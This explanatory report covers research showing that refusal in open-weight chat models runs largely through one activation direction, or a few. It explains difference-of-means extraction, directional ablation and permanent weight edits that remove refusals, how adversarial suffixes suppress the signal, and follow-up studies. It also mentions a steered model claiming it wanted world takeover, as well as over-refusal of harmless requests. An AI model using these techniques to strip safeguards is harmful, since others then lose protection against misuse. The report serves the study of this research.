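# The refusal direction in language models, the stripping of safeguards, and what it implies for sharing safety research with rivals

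## How do language models come to refuse, and why do public weights matter?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, which researchers call *refusal*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 chat models depends largely on one "direction" in the model's internal computation. Within weeks, other people were using the finding to remove refusal from models that anyone can download. To follow the dispute over whether publishing the finding was worth this consequence, a reader needs to know how refusal gets into a model, what a direction is, and what a developer gives up by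 making a model public.

### From base model to chat model

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers that set how strongly the parts of a large network act on one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with more than 100 contributors, describes how training sets these numbers. In the first and most expensive stage, *pretraining*, the model processes an immense quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts wrongly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a *base model*.

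A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since both often follow a question on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the training objective, because predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) on a web page differs from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". To address this, the researchers at OpenAI had a team of 40 contractors write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjusted the first model so that its answers scored well with the second. The three steps used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, far less data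 than pretraining uses. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3 without this training, which had 175 billion.

This training, which follows pretraining, is called *post-training*, and it produces a chat model. A model that has learned to follow instructions will also follow harmful ones if it is able to, as Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. Developers therefore add *safety fine-tuning*, further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with ordinary answers. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones takes more than spotting forbidden words. In an example from Jain and colleagues, "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are both harmless, though the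 first shares its verb, and the second its subject, with a request that a developer would want the model to refuse. Some harmful requests still get through after this training, and users complain that chatbots refuse innocent ones, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

Most companies publish little about how much of a model's training goes to safety. An exception is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released its training data along with the weights. Safety took up a small share of post-training, which was itself much shorter than pretraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger model, with 32 billion weights, spent about 47 days in pretraining and related stages and about 9 days in post-training. The first step of post-training for the version that reasons before it answers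 used about 2.25 million examples, of which about 86,000, just under 4%, came from safety datasets. Those examples don't fully account for the model's safety. Its score on the institute's safety tests was 64.8 after that first step and 83.6 in a later version that went through much longer reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs).

### What safety fine-tuning leaves in place

If refusal comes from a small amount of late training, the knowledge a model gained earlier should survive it, and most of the evidence suggests that it does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews work suggesting that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Leaving a subject out of the pretraining text seems to be the dependable way to keep it out of a model,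 though even this works better for some subjects than for others.

To study safety fine-tuning directly, Jain and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language, which let them define exactly which inputs counted as unsafe, and compared the models before and after fine-tuning. The weights changed very little, and the changes mainly affected how the models processed unsafe inputs. The models' internal representations of those inputs moved further from their representations of safe ones. Because models trained on an artificial language differ greatly from commercial chatbots, the researchers repeated the analysis where they could on two of Meta's Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

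*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a more recent preprint, examines the broader question of whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model turns that into an answer. One test used statements with and without a negation. For every model, including the base models, a simple classifier could use the internal states to tell almost without error whether a statement was true. Several base models still answered badly when asked, and post-training repaired their answers by changing how they used information they already had.

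This evidence bears only indirectly on refusal, since the test concerned truth. Laubrock also warns against thinking of post-training as a superficial change to the model's last stages of processing, because the weights responsible were in the early or middle layers of the models he traced. Still, the results together suggest that a chat model that declines to explain something usually retains the ability to explain it.

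### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of *layers*, several dozen in a typical model. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation*, which is often thousands of numbers long. The activations depend on the text, while the weights stay fixed as the model runs.

Almost all current language models share a design, the transformer, in which a layer does not replace the activation that reaches it. It adds something to it. Hence the name *residual stream*, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces to this habit of adding, for the running sum that passes up through the layers. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), lightly simplified, the state of a token after the last of $L$ layers is

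$$h_L = x + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta h_\ell$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers that the model starts from for that token and $\Delta h_\ell$ is the contribution of layer $\ell$. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and later layers can draw on it. Because the whole thing is a sum, researchers can also take it apart and ask what each piece does to the output.

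A *direction* is a fixed combination of the numbers in an activation. If an activation had only two numbers, it would mark a point on a map, and a direction would be a compass bearing. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) lies 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units along the bearing. The arithmetic is the same for activations with thousands of numbers.

This quantity matters because of a hypothesis that has guided much of *interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. The hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions, so an activation's position along the right direction tracks how strongly the concept is present in the text.

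Sentiment, whether a text is positive or negative, is an everyday example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. The simplest of their five methods took the difference between the average activations on positive adjectives and on negative ones. All five methods found similar directions. On a scale where 100% means that two directions coincide, every pair scored between 73% and 99%, while a random direction scored no more than about 2% against any of them.

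A direction can track a concept even if the model doesn't use it. In one example from Laubrock, classifiers could separate human-written from AI-written texts by the models' internal states, although the models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Tigges and colleagues therefore also tested whether changing a model's activations changed its output. While a model was completing a glowing film review, they shifted its activations step by step towards the negative end of the sentiment direction. The completions grew steadily more negative and remained more or less coherent. They also tried *ablation*, which removes the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction and leaves the rest alone. When a model had to classify phrases from real film reviews, ablating the sentiment direction reduced its accuracy above chance by 76%.

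"A single direction" is best read as meaning that one direction accounts for much, but not all, of a model's sentiment judgment, and how much varies with the text. In another test, the researchers replaced a text's value along their best direction with the value from a text of opposite sentiment. This reversed the model's judgment every time on simple template sentences, but only 53.5% of the time on phrases from real reviews. The models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion weights.

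### Closed models and open-weight models

Chat models differ in who holds the weights. With a *closed model*, the developer keeps the weights private and runs the model on machines it controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Refusal is then one *safeguard* (any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm) among several. Casper and colleagues list others: filters that screen requests and answers, checks on who the customers are, monitoring for misuse, and the ability to patch or withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and returned to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

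An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI also released one, gpt-oss-120b, which by Casper and colleagues' count was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot do the equivalent of the GPT-4o reversal for this model, because it can stop offering the files but cannot change or recall the copies people already have. It also cannot monitor those copies, since they run on other people's computers and need no internet connection. A developer may publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can leave it off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because a release is irreversible, everything a developer does before it matters more.

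This worry matters because open-weight models are capable. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models and found that the gap was shrinking. On some dangerous subjects, the gap was even smaller. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time.

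Public weights also have considerable benefits. They spread control over a powerful technology more widely, and they let outsiders do research that would otherwise require a job at the company. Casper and colleagues cite the independent safety studies that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. The refusal finding is another example, because Arditi and colleagues worked from the activations of open-weight models, which users of a closed model cannot see.

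### Three ways past a refusal

People often confuse three ways of getting a chat model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *jailbreaking*, a user writes a prompt that gets past the refusal, and the weights stay the same. *Retraining*, or fine-tuning against the safeguard, continues the model's training on new examples until it no longer refuses. *Internal editing* changes the model's activations or weights directly, without further training, using some knowledge of how they produce the refusal.

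The three methods require different access. Anyone who can prompt a model can attempt a jailbreak, whether the model is closed or open-weight. Retraining requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service, which some developers of closed models sell. Internal editing requires the weights themselves and an understanding of the model's workings. Hardly anyone had that understanding of refusal before 2024, although people had already removed refusals from open-weight models by retraining them.

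Interpretability researchers supplied that understanding for respectable reasons. Arditi and colleagues wrote that they hoped to contribute to the debate on the responsible release of models. But knowing where refusal sits in a model helps someone who wants to remove it about as much as someone who wants to strengthen it. If only closed models had this weakness, their developers could have learned of it privately and changed their models before anyone else heard. Developers can't repair open-weight models already in circulation, and a published finding is as hard to recall as the weights. A safety finding that also shows how to remove a safeguard could be shared with the public, the developers whose models it affects, rival companies or foreign governments, and a reason to tell one of them is not automatically a reason to tell another.

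## What did the 2024 study find, and how strong was its evidence?

The study grew out of a 2023 search by Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso for a refusal *circuit*, a small set of a model's components that together produce a refusal. *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), a forum post on their early experiments, covers one model, the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all asking in the same form how to make something, so that only the object differed. They then recorded the model's activations on a harmful request and copied some of them into the model while it processed a harmless one, to see which ones made it refuse.

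When the right activations were copied in from a harmful request, the model declined to explain how to make a pie and warned that baking without proper training could be dangerous. Because its answer was still about pie, the copied activations seemed to carry the harmfulness of the original request but not its subject. Arditi and Obeso traced most of the effect to six *attention heads*, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Copying only the output of those six heads had a weaker effect, and the model offered to help with the pie but ruled out drugs and underage labour as ingredients. When they doubled that output, the model refused outright.

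The reverse experiment failed. Arditi told a reader that the model still refused harmful requests when the researchers switched off the six heads, or replaced their output with the output from a harmless request. The heads were enough to cause a refusal but weren't necessary for one.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues first announced their result in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024). They reported that more work along these lines had given them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight. In hindsight, they suggest that a behaviour that comes from fine-tuning may have no clear circuit if fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to activations and creates few new mechanisms, which is roughly what Jain and colleagues found in their small models. The team switched from asking which components produce refusal to asking what those components write into the residual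 stream. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who supervised the project, later called the direction "a fallback idea" that Arditi had built from partial results.

The new hypothesis was that many kinds of harmful requests activate one shared feature inside the model, and that the model refuses when that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The forum post was published on 27 April 2024 and the full paper in June. The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that year.

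### Difference of means, ablation and addition

To find a candidate for the feature, the researchers ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted one average from the other. This *difference of means* is the simplest of the methods that Tigges and colleagues had used for sentiment. In symbols,

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

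where each $\mu$ is an average activation. Every layer has its own difference, so the researchers compared the candidates on requests that they had set aside for the purpose, and kept one direction for each model.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The harmless requests average (0, 2) and the harmful ones average (4, 2). The difference is (4, 0), which lies entirely along the first number. The second number has the same average in both sets, and might track something unrelated, such as how long an answer the request calls for.

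Ablation, as in the sentiment experiments, takes away the part of an activation $a$ that lies along the direction:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Here $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, so (1, 0) in the example. A harmful request with activation (4.5, 3) has a component of 4.5 along $\hat r$, which ablation removes, leaving (0, 3). A harmless request with activation (0.2, 3) also becomes (0, 3), but this is a much smaller change. If later layers use the first number to determine whether the model refuses, they can no longer distinguish the two requests, so they process both as harmless.

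Adding the difference (4, 0) has the opposite effect. It moves the harmless request at (0.2, 3) to (4.2, 3), where the first number is typical of a harmful request and the second is unchanged. A model that relies on the first number should refuse this request, though nothing in its wording is objectionable.

Both interventions check that the model actually uses the direction. Ablation tests whether refusal needs the direction, while addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce a refusal when the usual cause is missing. The six attention heads from 2023 had passed the second kind of test but failed the first.

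### What happened in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tried both interventions on 13 open-weight chat models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models ranged in size from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware, harassment and breaches of privacy. They tested addition on 100 harmless requests, compared with 128 in the forum post.

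Both predictions held in every model. Ablating the direction made the models answer most of the requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse ordinary requests. In one example from the forum post, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful". When asked why gamification matters in education, it answered that gamification can be addictive and has no place there.

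The ablation result is stronger evidence than the result on harmless requests. Researchers already knew how to make a model refuse more, which is why the forum post describes the result on harmless requests as unsurprising. That result also came from a heavy intervention. When a reader remarked on how large the effect was compared with earlier work, Arditi pointed out that his team had shifted the activations at every token, including the tokens the model generated in its reply. A large enough change to a network's activations will often produce some striking behaviour. Getting a model to stop refusing while it still writes sensible text is harder, and earlier attempts had mostly failed.

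Still, the addition result is more persuasive than it looks. In the April version, the researchers chose each model's direction only by how well ablating it removed refusals, without considering whether adding it would cause them. The selection method is therefore less likely to explain why adding the direction also caused refusals.

Ablation also didn't remove every refusal. One reader of the forum post put the remaining share at 2 to 7% and asked whether another direction might be responsible. The 2024 experiments can't answer that question, because showing that one direction has a large effect doesn't rule out others. Later researchers did report several.

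### Why the rest of the model mostly survived

If ablation had badly damaged the models, their failure to refuse would mean little, since a model that writes gibberish also doesn't refuse. The forum post contained no systematic check for such damage. When a reader raised the issue, Arditi agreed that it mattered and listed the tests the team was planning for the paper.

The researchers compared the models on four standard tests before and after removing the refusal direction. In most models, scores barely changed on the three that measure knowledge and reasoning: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The largest model in each family scored between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points lower on the fourth, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

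The toy example suggests why the damage was small. Ablation moved the harmless activation from 0.2 to 0 along the first number and left the second unchanged. A single direction is also a small part of a real activation. Mostly, though, ablation does little damage because harmless requests have almost no component along the direction to begin with. Arditi reported this for most harmless prompts in the real models, and the toy example assumes it by placing the harmless average at 0. If the harmless and harmful averages had been 10 and 14, the difference would still be 4, but ablation would shift harmless activations by an average of 10 units.

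It also suggests why TruthfulQA might be the exception. The test asks about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and other subjects on which chat models tend to be guarded. Such a question might have a component of 1.5 along the direction, compared with 0.2 for a recipe, so ablation would change it more. The scores fit this explanation but can't confirm it on their own. The loss was modest, but it appeared in the largest model in each of the five families, so the abstract's claim of "minimal effect on other capabilities" is more accurate for arithmetic than for truthfulness.

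Someone who has the weights can also edit them to make the change permanent. The model then runs as usual and rarely refuses.

### How good were the measurements?

The researchers could not read every answer, so they scored the answers automatically in two ways. The first method counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI assistant". This check is easy to run but crude, because a model can refuse in words that aren't on the list, or apologise and then comply.

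The second score came from Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that reads a request and its answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. Each score partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. Arditi gave the example of a damaged model that only repeats the word "turtle". The phrase list would count this model as no longer refusing, but Llama Guard 2 would label its output safe, so it would not count as a successful jailbreak. When both scores change together, the model has most likely begun to write the kind of text it used to refuse to write.

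Neither score measures whether that text was useful. An unsafe label means that the judge classified an answer as harmful, but the instructions in it might not work or might add nothing to what a search engine turns up. The judge is a language model and makes mistakes, and the forum post reports no check of its labels against human readers. The researchers used only the phrase list for harmless requests, which matters less because the induced refusals tended to be blatant. The study is therefore good evidence about whether models refuse, but rather weak evidence about how dangerous they become when they don't.

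The results also varied by model family. Developers often give a chat model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which it reads before the user's request. On a second set of harmful requests, the altered Qwen models gave harmful answers about equally often with and without their default system prompts, but the altered Llama 2 models gave far fewer with theirs. One reading is that the alteration removed the refusals that training had instilled, but the Llama 2 models could still refuse by following an instruction to avoid harm, as they would any other instruction.

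Early outside attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. One reader of the forum post reproduced the result on several models but struggled with Llama 3, where the intervention worked on only some narrow prompts. This is weak evidence against the finding, since the reader may have made a mistake, but picking a good direction did take some care. The researchers thought that a better method than the difference of means might yield a cleaner direction.

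The paper's weakest part is its account of how adversarial suffixes work. An *adversarial suffix* is a string of text, often meaningless to a human reader, that is found by automated search and gets a model to comply with a harmful request when a user appends it. Arditi described the team's analysis in reply to a reader. A suffix can't change the activations on the request before it, because a token's activation doesn't depend on later text, and the refusal direction was strong on the request with or without the suffix. On the tokens just before the model's answer, the direction was strong for a plain request but much weaker with the adversarial suffix. A random suffix of the same length weakened it much less. It seems that the model detected the harmful request, but the suffix kept that signal from reaching the point where the answer starts.

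The comparison with a random suffix supports this explanation by ruling out the possibility that any extra text would have had the same effect. But the paper analyzes only one suffix on one model, while the abstract refers to "adversarial suffixes" in general. Jailbreaks that rely on role-play or a persuasive story may work differently, and Arditi wrote in that same reply that the team had not yet examined them.

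### What does the direction represent?

The researchers named it the refusal direction "for convenience". They add in the forum post that it may represent harm or danger, or nothing that a person would recognise as a concept. The study's design makes it hard to tell, because the models refused all the harmful requests it used and answered the harmless ones. A direction that separates the two sets could track the harmfulness of the request, the model's coming refusal, or a mixture of both.

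The forum post gives one further piece of evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but it is weaker than it appears. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the axes along which the activations varied most. Only the first axis separated harmful from harmless requests, and from a certain layer onwards it coincided with the difference of means. They took this as strong evidence, but when a collection consists of two well-separated groups, the axis of greatest variation will usually run from one group to the other, whatever the groups are. The result does show that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones very clearly, though it adds little about how that separation leads to a refusal.

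Testing whether a direction tracks harm or refusal requires harmful requests that the model answers anyway, which jailbreaks provide. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues extracted directions from harmful and harmless requests in Vicuna 13B, an open-weight chat model. According to Arditi's summary, these directions separated the two kinds of request with 90% accuracy, and still did so after the researchers appended jailbreaks that stopped the model from refusing. Those directions therefore tracked harm, not refusal. In Arditi and colleagues' suffix analysis, by contrast, the direction weakened just before the answer when the jailbreak worked. This suggests that it tracked something closer to refusal, but the comparison is loose because the teams used different models and may have measured at different places in the text.

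Other hints suggest that the direction may represent harmfulness. Adding it to the Gemma model produced a refusal on moral grounds, describing a reading list as unethical. The intervention may have made the model treat the request as harmful and therefore refuse, or it may have triggered a refusal directly, followed by the sort of reason that usually accompanies one. When a reader asked whether models without safety training also contain the direction, Arditi replied that preliminary evidence suggested they do, and that base models seemed to learn some feature for harmfulness, which safety fine-tuning then connected to refusal.

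What the direction represents matters little for the practical result, since ablation removes refusals either way, but it does matter for the scientific claim. The claim that refusal is mediated by a single direction is true in the sense that refusal in these models largely depends on whether the direction is present. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* does not explain how a model computes the direction from the text of a request or how it turns the direction into a refusal, as its limitations section acknowledges.

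Some readers also disputed what the success proved about interpretability. Nanda defended the project as a check on the field's methods, because researchers who look for interpretable structure in a network can easily fool themselves, and changing a behaviour that many people care about in widely used models is harder to fake than a suggestive picture. A sceptical commenter replied that the test would count only if the method did something useful that existing techniques could not. He said that anyone could already retrain refusals away, so the result did not reduce his doubts about the underlying theory. Both have a point, since the experiment showed that the researchers had found something in the model that controls refusal, but a crude way of controlling a behaviour can work very well and still leave most of the mechanism unexplained.

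### Who found it first?

The sharpest dispute was over credit. Soon after the forum post appeared, Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, passed on a comment from Zou that a section of their 2023 paper "shows exactly this". The paper's public code also included a demonstration that jailbroke a Llama 2 model by shifting its activations towards harmlessness. The forum post mentioned neither the section nor the demonstration. In a second comment, Zou wrote that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though he acknowledged that the norms for a blog post are weaker.

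On 28 April, Arditi and his colleagues added a section on related work and removed the lines that had invited readers to cite the post. Arditi apologised for the missing citation but denied that the two pieces of work were the same. By his account, the earlier section studied one model and used its direction to make that model refuse jailbreak attempts more often. It did not report removing refusals. The demonstration did remove a refusal, but only for one prompt on one model, and Arditi said that his team had not known of it.

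Much of the disagreement is about whether ablating a direction is the same as subtracting it. Zou thought it more or less was. He reasoned that if adding a direction causes refusals, subtracting it should prevent them, and that either experiment shows a single direction is responsible. His team had also tried projection, the operation underlying ablation, and had not found it worth the added complexity. Arditi replied that his team had tried plain subtraction and could not reliably remove refusals that way while keeping the text coherent.

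The toy example shows how both could be reporting honestly. Subtracting (4, 0) from a harmful request at (4.5, 3) gives (0.5, 3), close to the (0, 3) that ablation gives. But subtraction would leave a strongly harmful request at (7, 3) with 3 units, which might still draw a refusal, and would move a harmless request at (0.2, 3) to (−3.8, 3), far from anything the model normally processes. Ablation moves all three to (0, 3). The two operations can therefore look alike on a single well-chosen prompt, and the difference emerges only over many prompts. Arditi tentatively suggested that refusal may be more like a switch, for which "off" means zero and there is no meaningful negative, whereas sentiment comes in degrees on both sides of neutral, so it makes sense to push it either way.

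Zou and colleagues were not the first either. Nina Panickssery, then publishing as Nina Rimsky, had computed a refusal direction for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model in *Red teaming language models via activation engineering* (2023). She built it from pairs of answers to the same question, one declining and one responding, and subtracted it while the model answered questions it normally avoided. Most of these were questions of opinion or about the model itself. The resulting answers included claims that it loved cereal and wanted to take over the world, and some rambled or contradicted themselves. She wanted to test safety training, and argued that if a small change inside a model is enough to bring out a behaviour, an unusual prompt might bring it out too.

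During the dispute, Panickssery described this as an early version that damaged the model's coherence too much to be useful. A larger study, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), had found a similar limit. According to the forum post, steering against refusal changed which multiple-choice answers the model picked but did not get it to write answers that it would normally refuse to give. Panickssery therefore agreed with Arditi about what was new. She wrote that it is easy to make a model refuse somewhat less but hard to remove refusal altogether without getting the details right. Hendrycks answered that his team's models had stayed coherent too, and that their paper also included interventions at several layers and edits to weights. Panickssery looked again and found no edit of the same kind. She was not neutral, because she had mentored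 Arditi and Obeso's first experiments, and she later became a co-author of the conference paper.

The quarrel ended quickly. Nanda agreed publicly that the 2023 paper was highly relevant and promised to cite it, and Hendrycks wrote that a fair citation would resolve the matter. Nanda later played down the 2024 study's novelty further. In a review of the forum post, he writes that he had considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions, and that he often meets people who wrongly credit the study with inventing the technique of steering models along them.

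The idea of pushing a model away from refusal along a direction was therefore public by 2023, in a forum post and in the code for a well-known paper. Arditi and colleagues added evidence that it worked on 13 models from five families, with an operation that left most other abilities intact. This evidence turned an anecdote into a scientific finding and made the method worth trying for someone who wanted a model that doesn't refuse.

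## Is refusal really a single direction?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* could mean three things. The weakest claim is that changing a model's activations along one direction is enough to change whether it refuses. A stronger claim is that no other direction has the same effect. The third is that the direction represents "refuse", rather than "this is harmful" or something else that harmful requests have in common.

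Arditi and colleagues mainly tested whether one direction is enough to control refusal. Later researchers confirmed in many more settings that it usually is, but they also found good evidence that other refusal directions exist. What the direction represents seems to depend on where in the text researchers measure it, and probably on the model.

### From one language to another

The 2024 experiments used English requests. If the direction tracked only the habits of English refusals, such as opening with an apology, it should have little effect on answers in Thai. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 572 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba.

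They first extracted a refusal direction from English requests and ablated it in models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The models then complied with many more harmful requests in every language. They also extracted directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests and ablated each one in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Whichever language the direction came from, compliance rose to around 90% or more in every language where the models had previously refused reliably.

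Yoruba was the exception, because the models refused much less often in it to begin with. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 complied with 57% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, Qwen 2.5 with 74% and Llama 3.1 with 83%. In English the figures were 0.4%, 9.6% and 1.9%. Ablating the English direction still raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, so some of its refusals there depended on the same direction.

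The refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why one can replace another, but the distance between harmful and harmless requests varied. In several languages other than English, the models separated the two poorly, so a harmful request produced only a weak signal to refuse. A model that answers harmful questions in Yoruba may therefore have a working refusal mechanism that those questions seldom trigger.

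"Universal" is a strong word for this result, since every request was a translation of an English one. The experiment shows that models handle one list of harms in much the same way across languages, but not whether they would refuse what Thai or Yoruba speakers themselves consider harmful. It does rule out that the direction is just a quirk of English phrasing.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A question may lack necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or assume that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance from four public test sets. Six involved safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Two involved the model's limitations,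 and two involved incomplete or ambiguous questions. The last was harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

The researchers computed a difference of means for each category in three chat models, versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared the resulting directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or the model's limitations.

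Joad and colleagues then added each direction in turn while the models responded to 100 harmless requests and 100 that they should refuse. They had chosen the requests so that the unaltered models refused 50% of each group. Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones.

Some of this agreement is a ceiling effect. Once a model refuses nearly everything, two directions can't differ much in how often they make it refuse. The researchers also tried weaker interventions and report that the directions still produced much the same trade-off between warranted and unwarranted refusals, although those for non-safety categories took effect a little more gradually. In one clear failure, adding the direction for incomplete questions left Qwen refusing about half of each group, as it had before. The abstract's description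 of the trade-offs as "nearly identical" is therefore slightly too strong.

The directions differed more in how they made a model refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that the model is not a person, and the one for incomplete questions produced short replies expressing confusion. Some of the safety directions produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

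An invented example shows how different directions can have the same effect on refusal. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is a general signal to refuse, the second tracks harm and the third tracks missing information. The direction for harmful requests might be (1, 1, 0), and the direction for incomplete questions (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, typical of the real pairs, but adding 4 times either direction raises the first number by 4. If the first number determines whether later layers produce a refusal and the other two determine its wording, both directions cause equally many refusals, in different styles.

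Joad and colleagues found evidence of such a shared part using *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break an activation into a few components from a large dictionary. Some components were active in many kinds of refusal. Many others, such as one for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few categories. The 11 directions seem to be different mixtures of shared and specialised components.

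The example also fits the ablation results. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. In the example, ablating (1, 1, 0) turns a harmful request at (4, 4, 0) into (0, 0, 0), which has no refusal signal. An incomplete question at (4, 0, 4) becomes (2, −2, 4), which keeps half of its refusal signal.

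This account has some gaps. The researchers had suitable autoencoders only for Gemma and Llama. They also read the activations just before the answer begins, when any refusal has probably already been determined. The shared components could therefore help produce the refusal, while the earlier processes that lead to it could have little in common.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four requests, with the same topic and form within each set. In each set, the model should refuse one request because it can't know the answer, refuse another because answering would be unsafe, and answer the other two. At the layer where the directions for these two kinds of refusal were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested. Differences between them emerged mainly in later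 layers. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first moves towards refusing and then towards a particular reason for it.

A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The direction for safety refusals therefore seems to contain more of what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

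These similarities are higher than most of those in the 11-category study, perhaps because Son and colleagues matched the wording so closely. A difference of means captures anything that differs between two sets of requests, including their topics. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 1.7B, the difference of means between refusals and wrong answers partly reflected the topic of the questions and how current it was. That study concerned questions the model couldn't answer and did not test safety refusals. Still, some of the apparent variety among refusal directions may come from researchers' choice of requests.

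### Cones and independent directions

A weaker version of the single-direction claim could survive if all 11 directions work through one shared component, which would then be the true refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence against this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used optimisation, instead of averaging activations, to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

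They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. They describe such a region as a *concept cone*, which contains every mixture of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_N$ are the basic directions, at right angles to one another, and at least one $\lambda_i$ must be above zero. If the basic directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0), which subtracts a multiple of the second direction. A one-dimensional cone is the single direction described in 2024.

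Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions in a cone had only weak effects. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions. The researchers suggest this is because longer activations leave more room for separate directions. An activation has 5,120 numbers in the Qwen model with 14 billion weights and 1,536 in the one with 1.5 billion.

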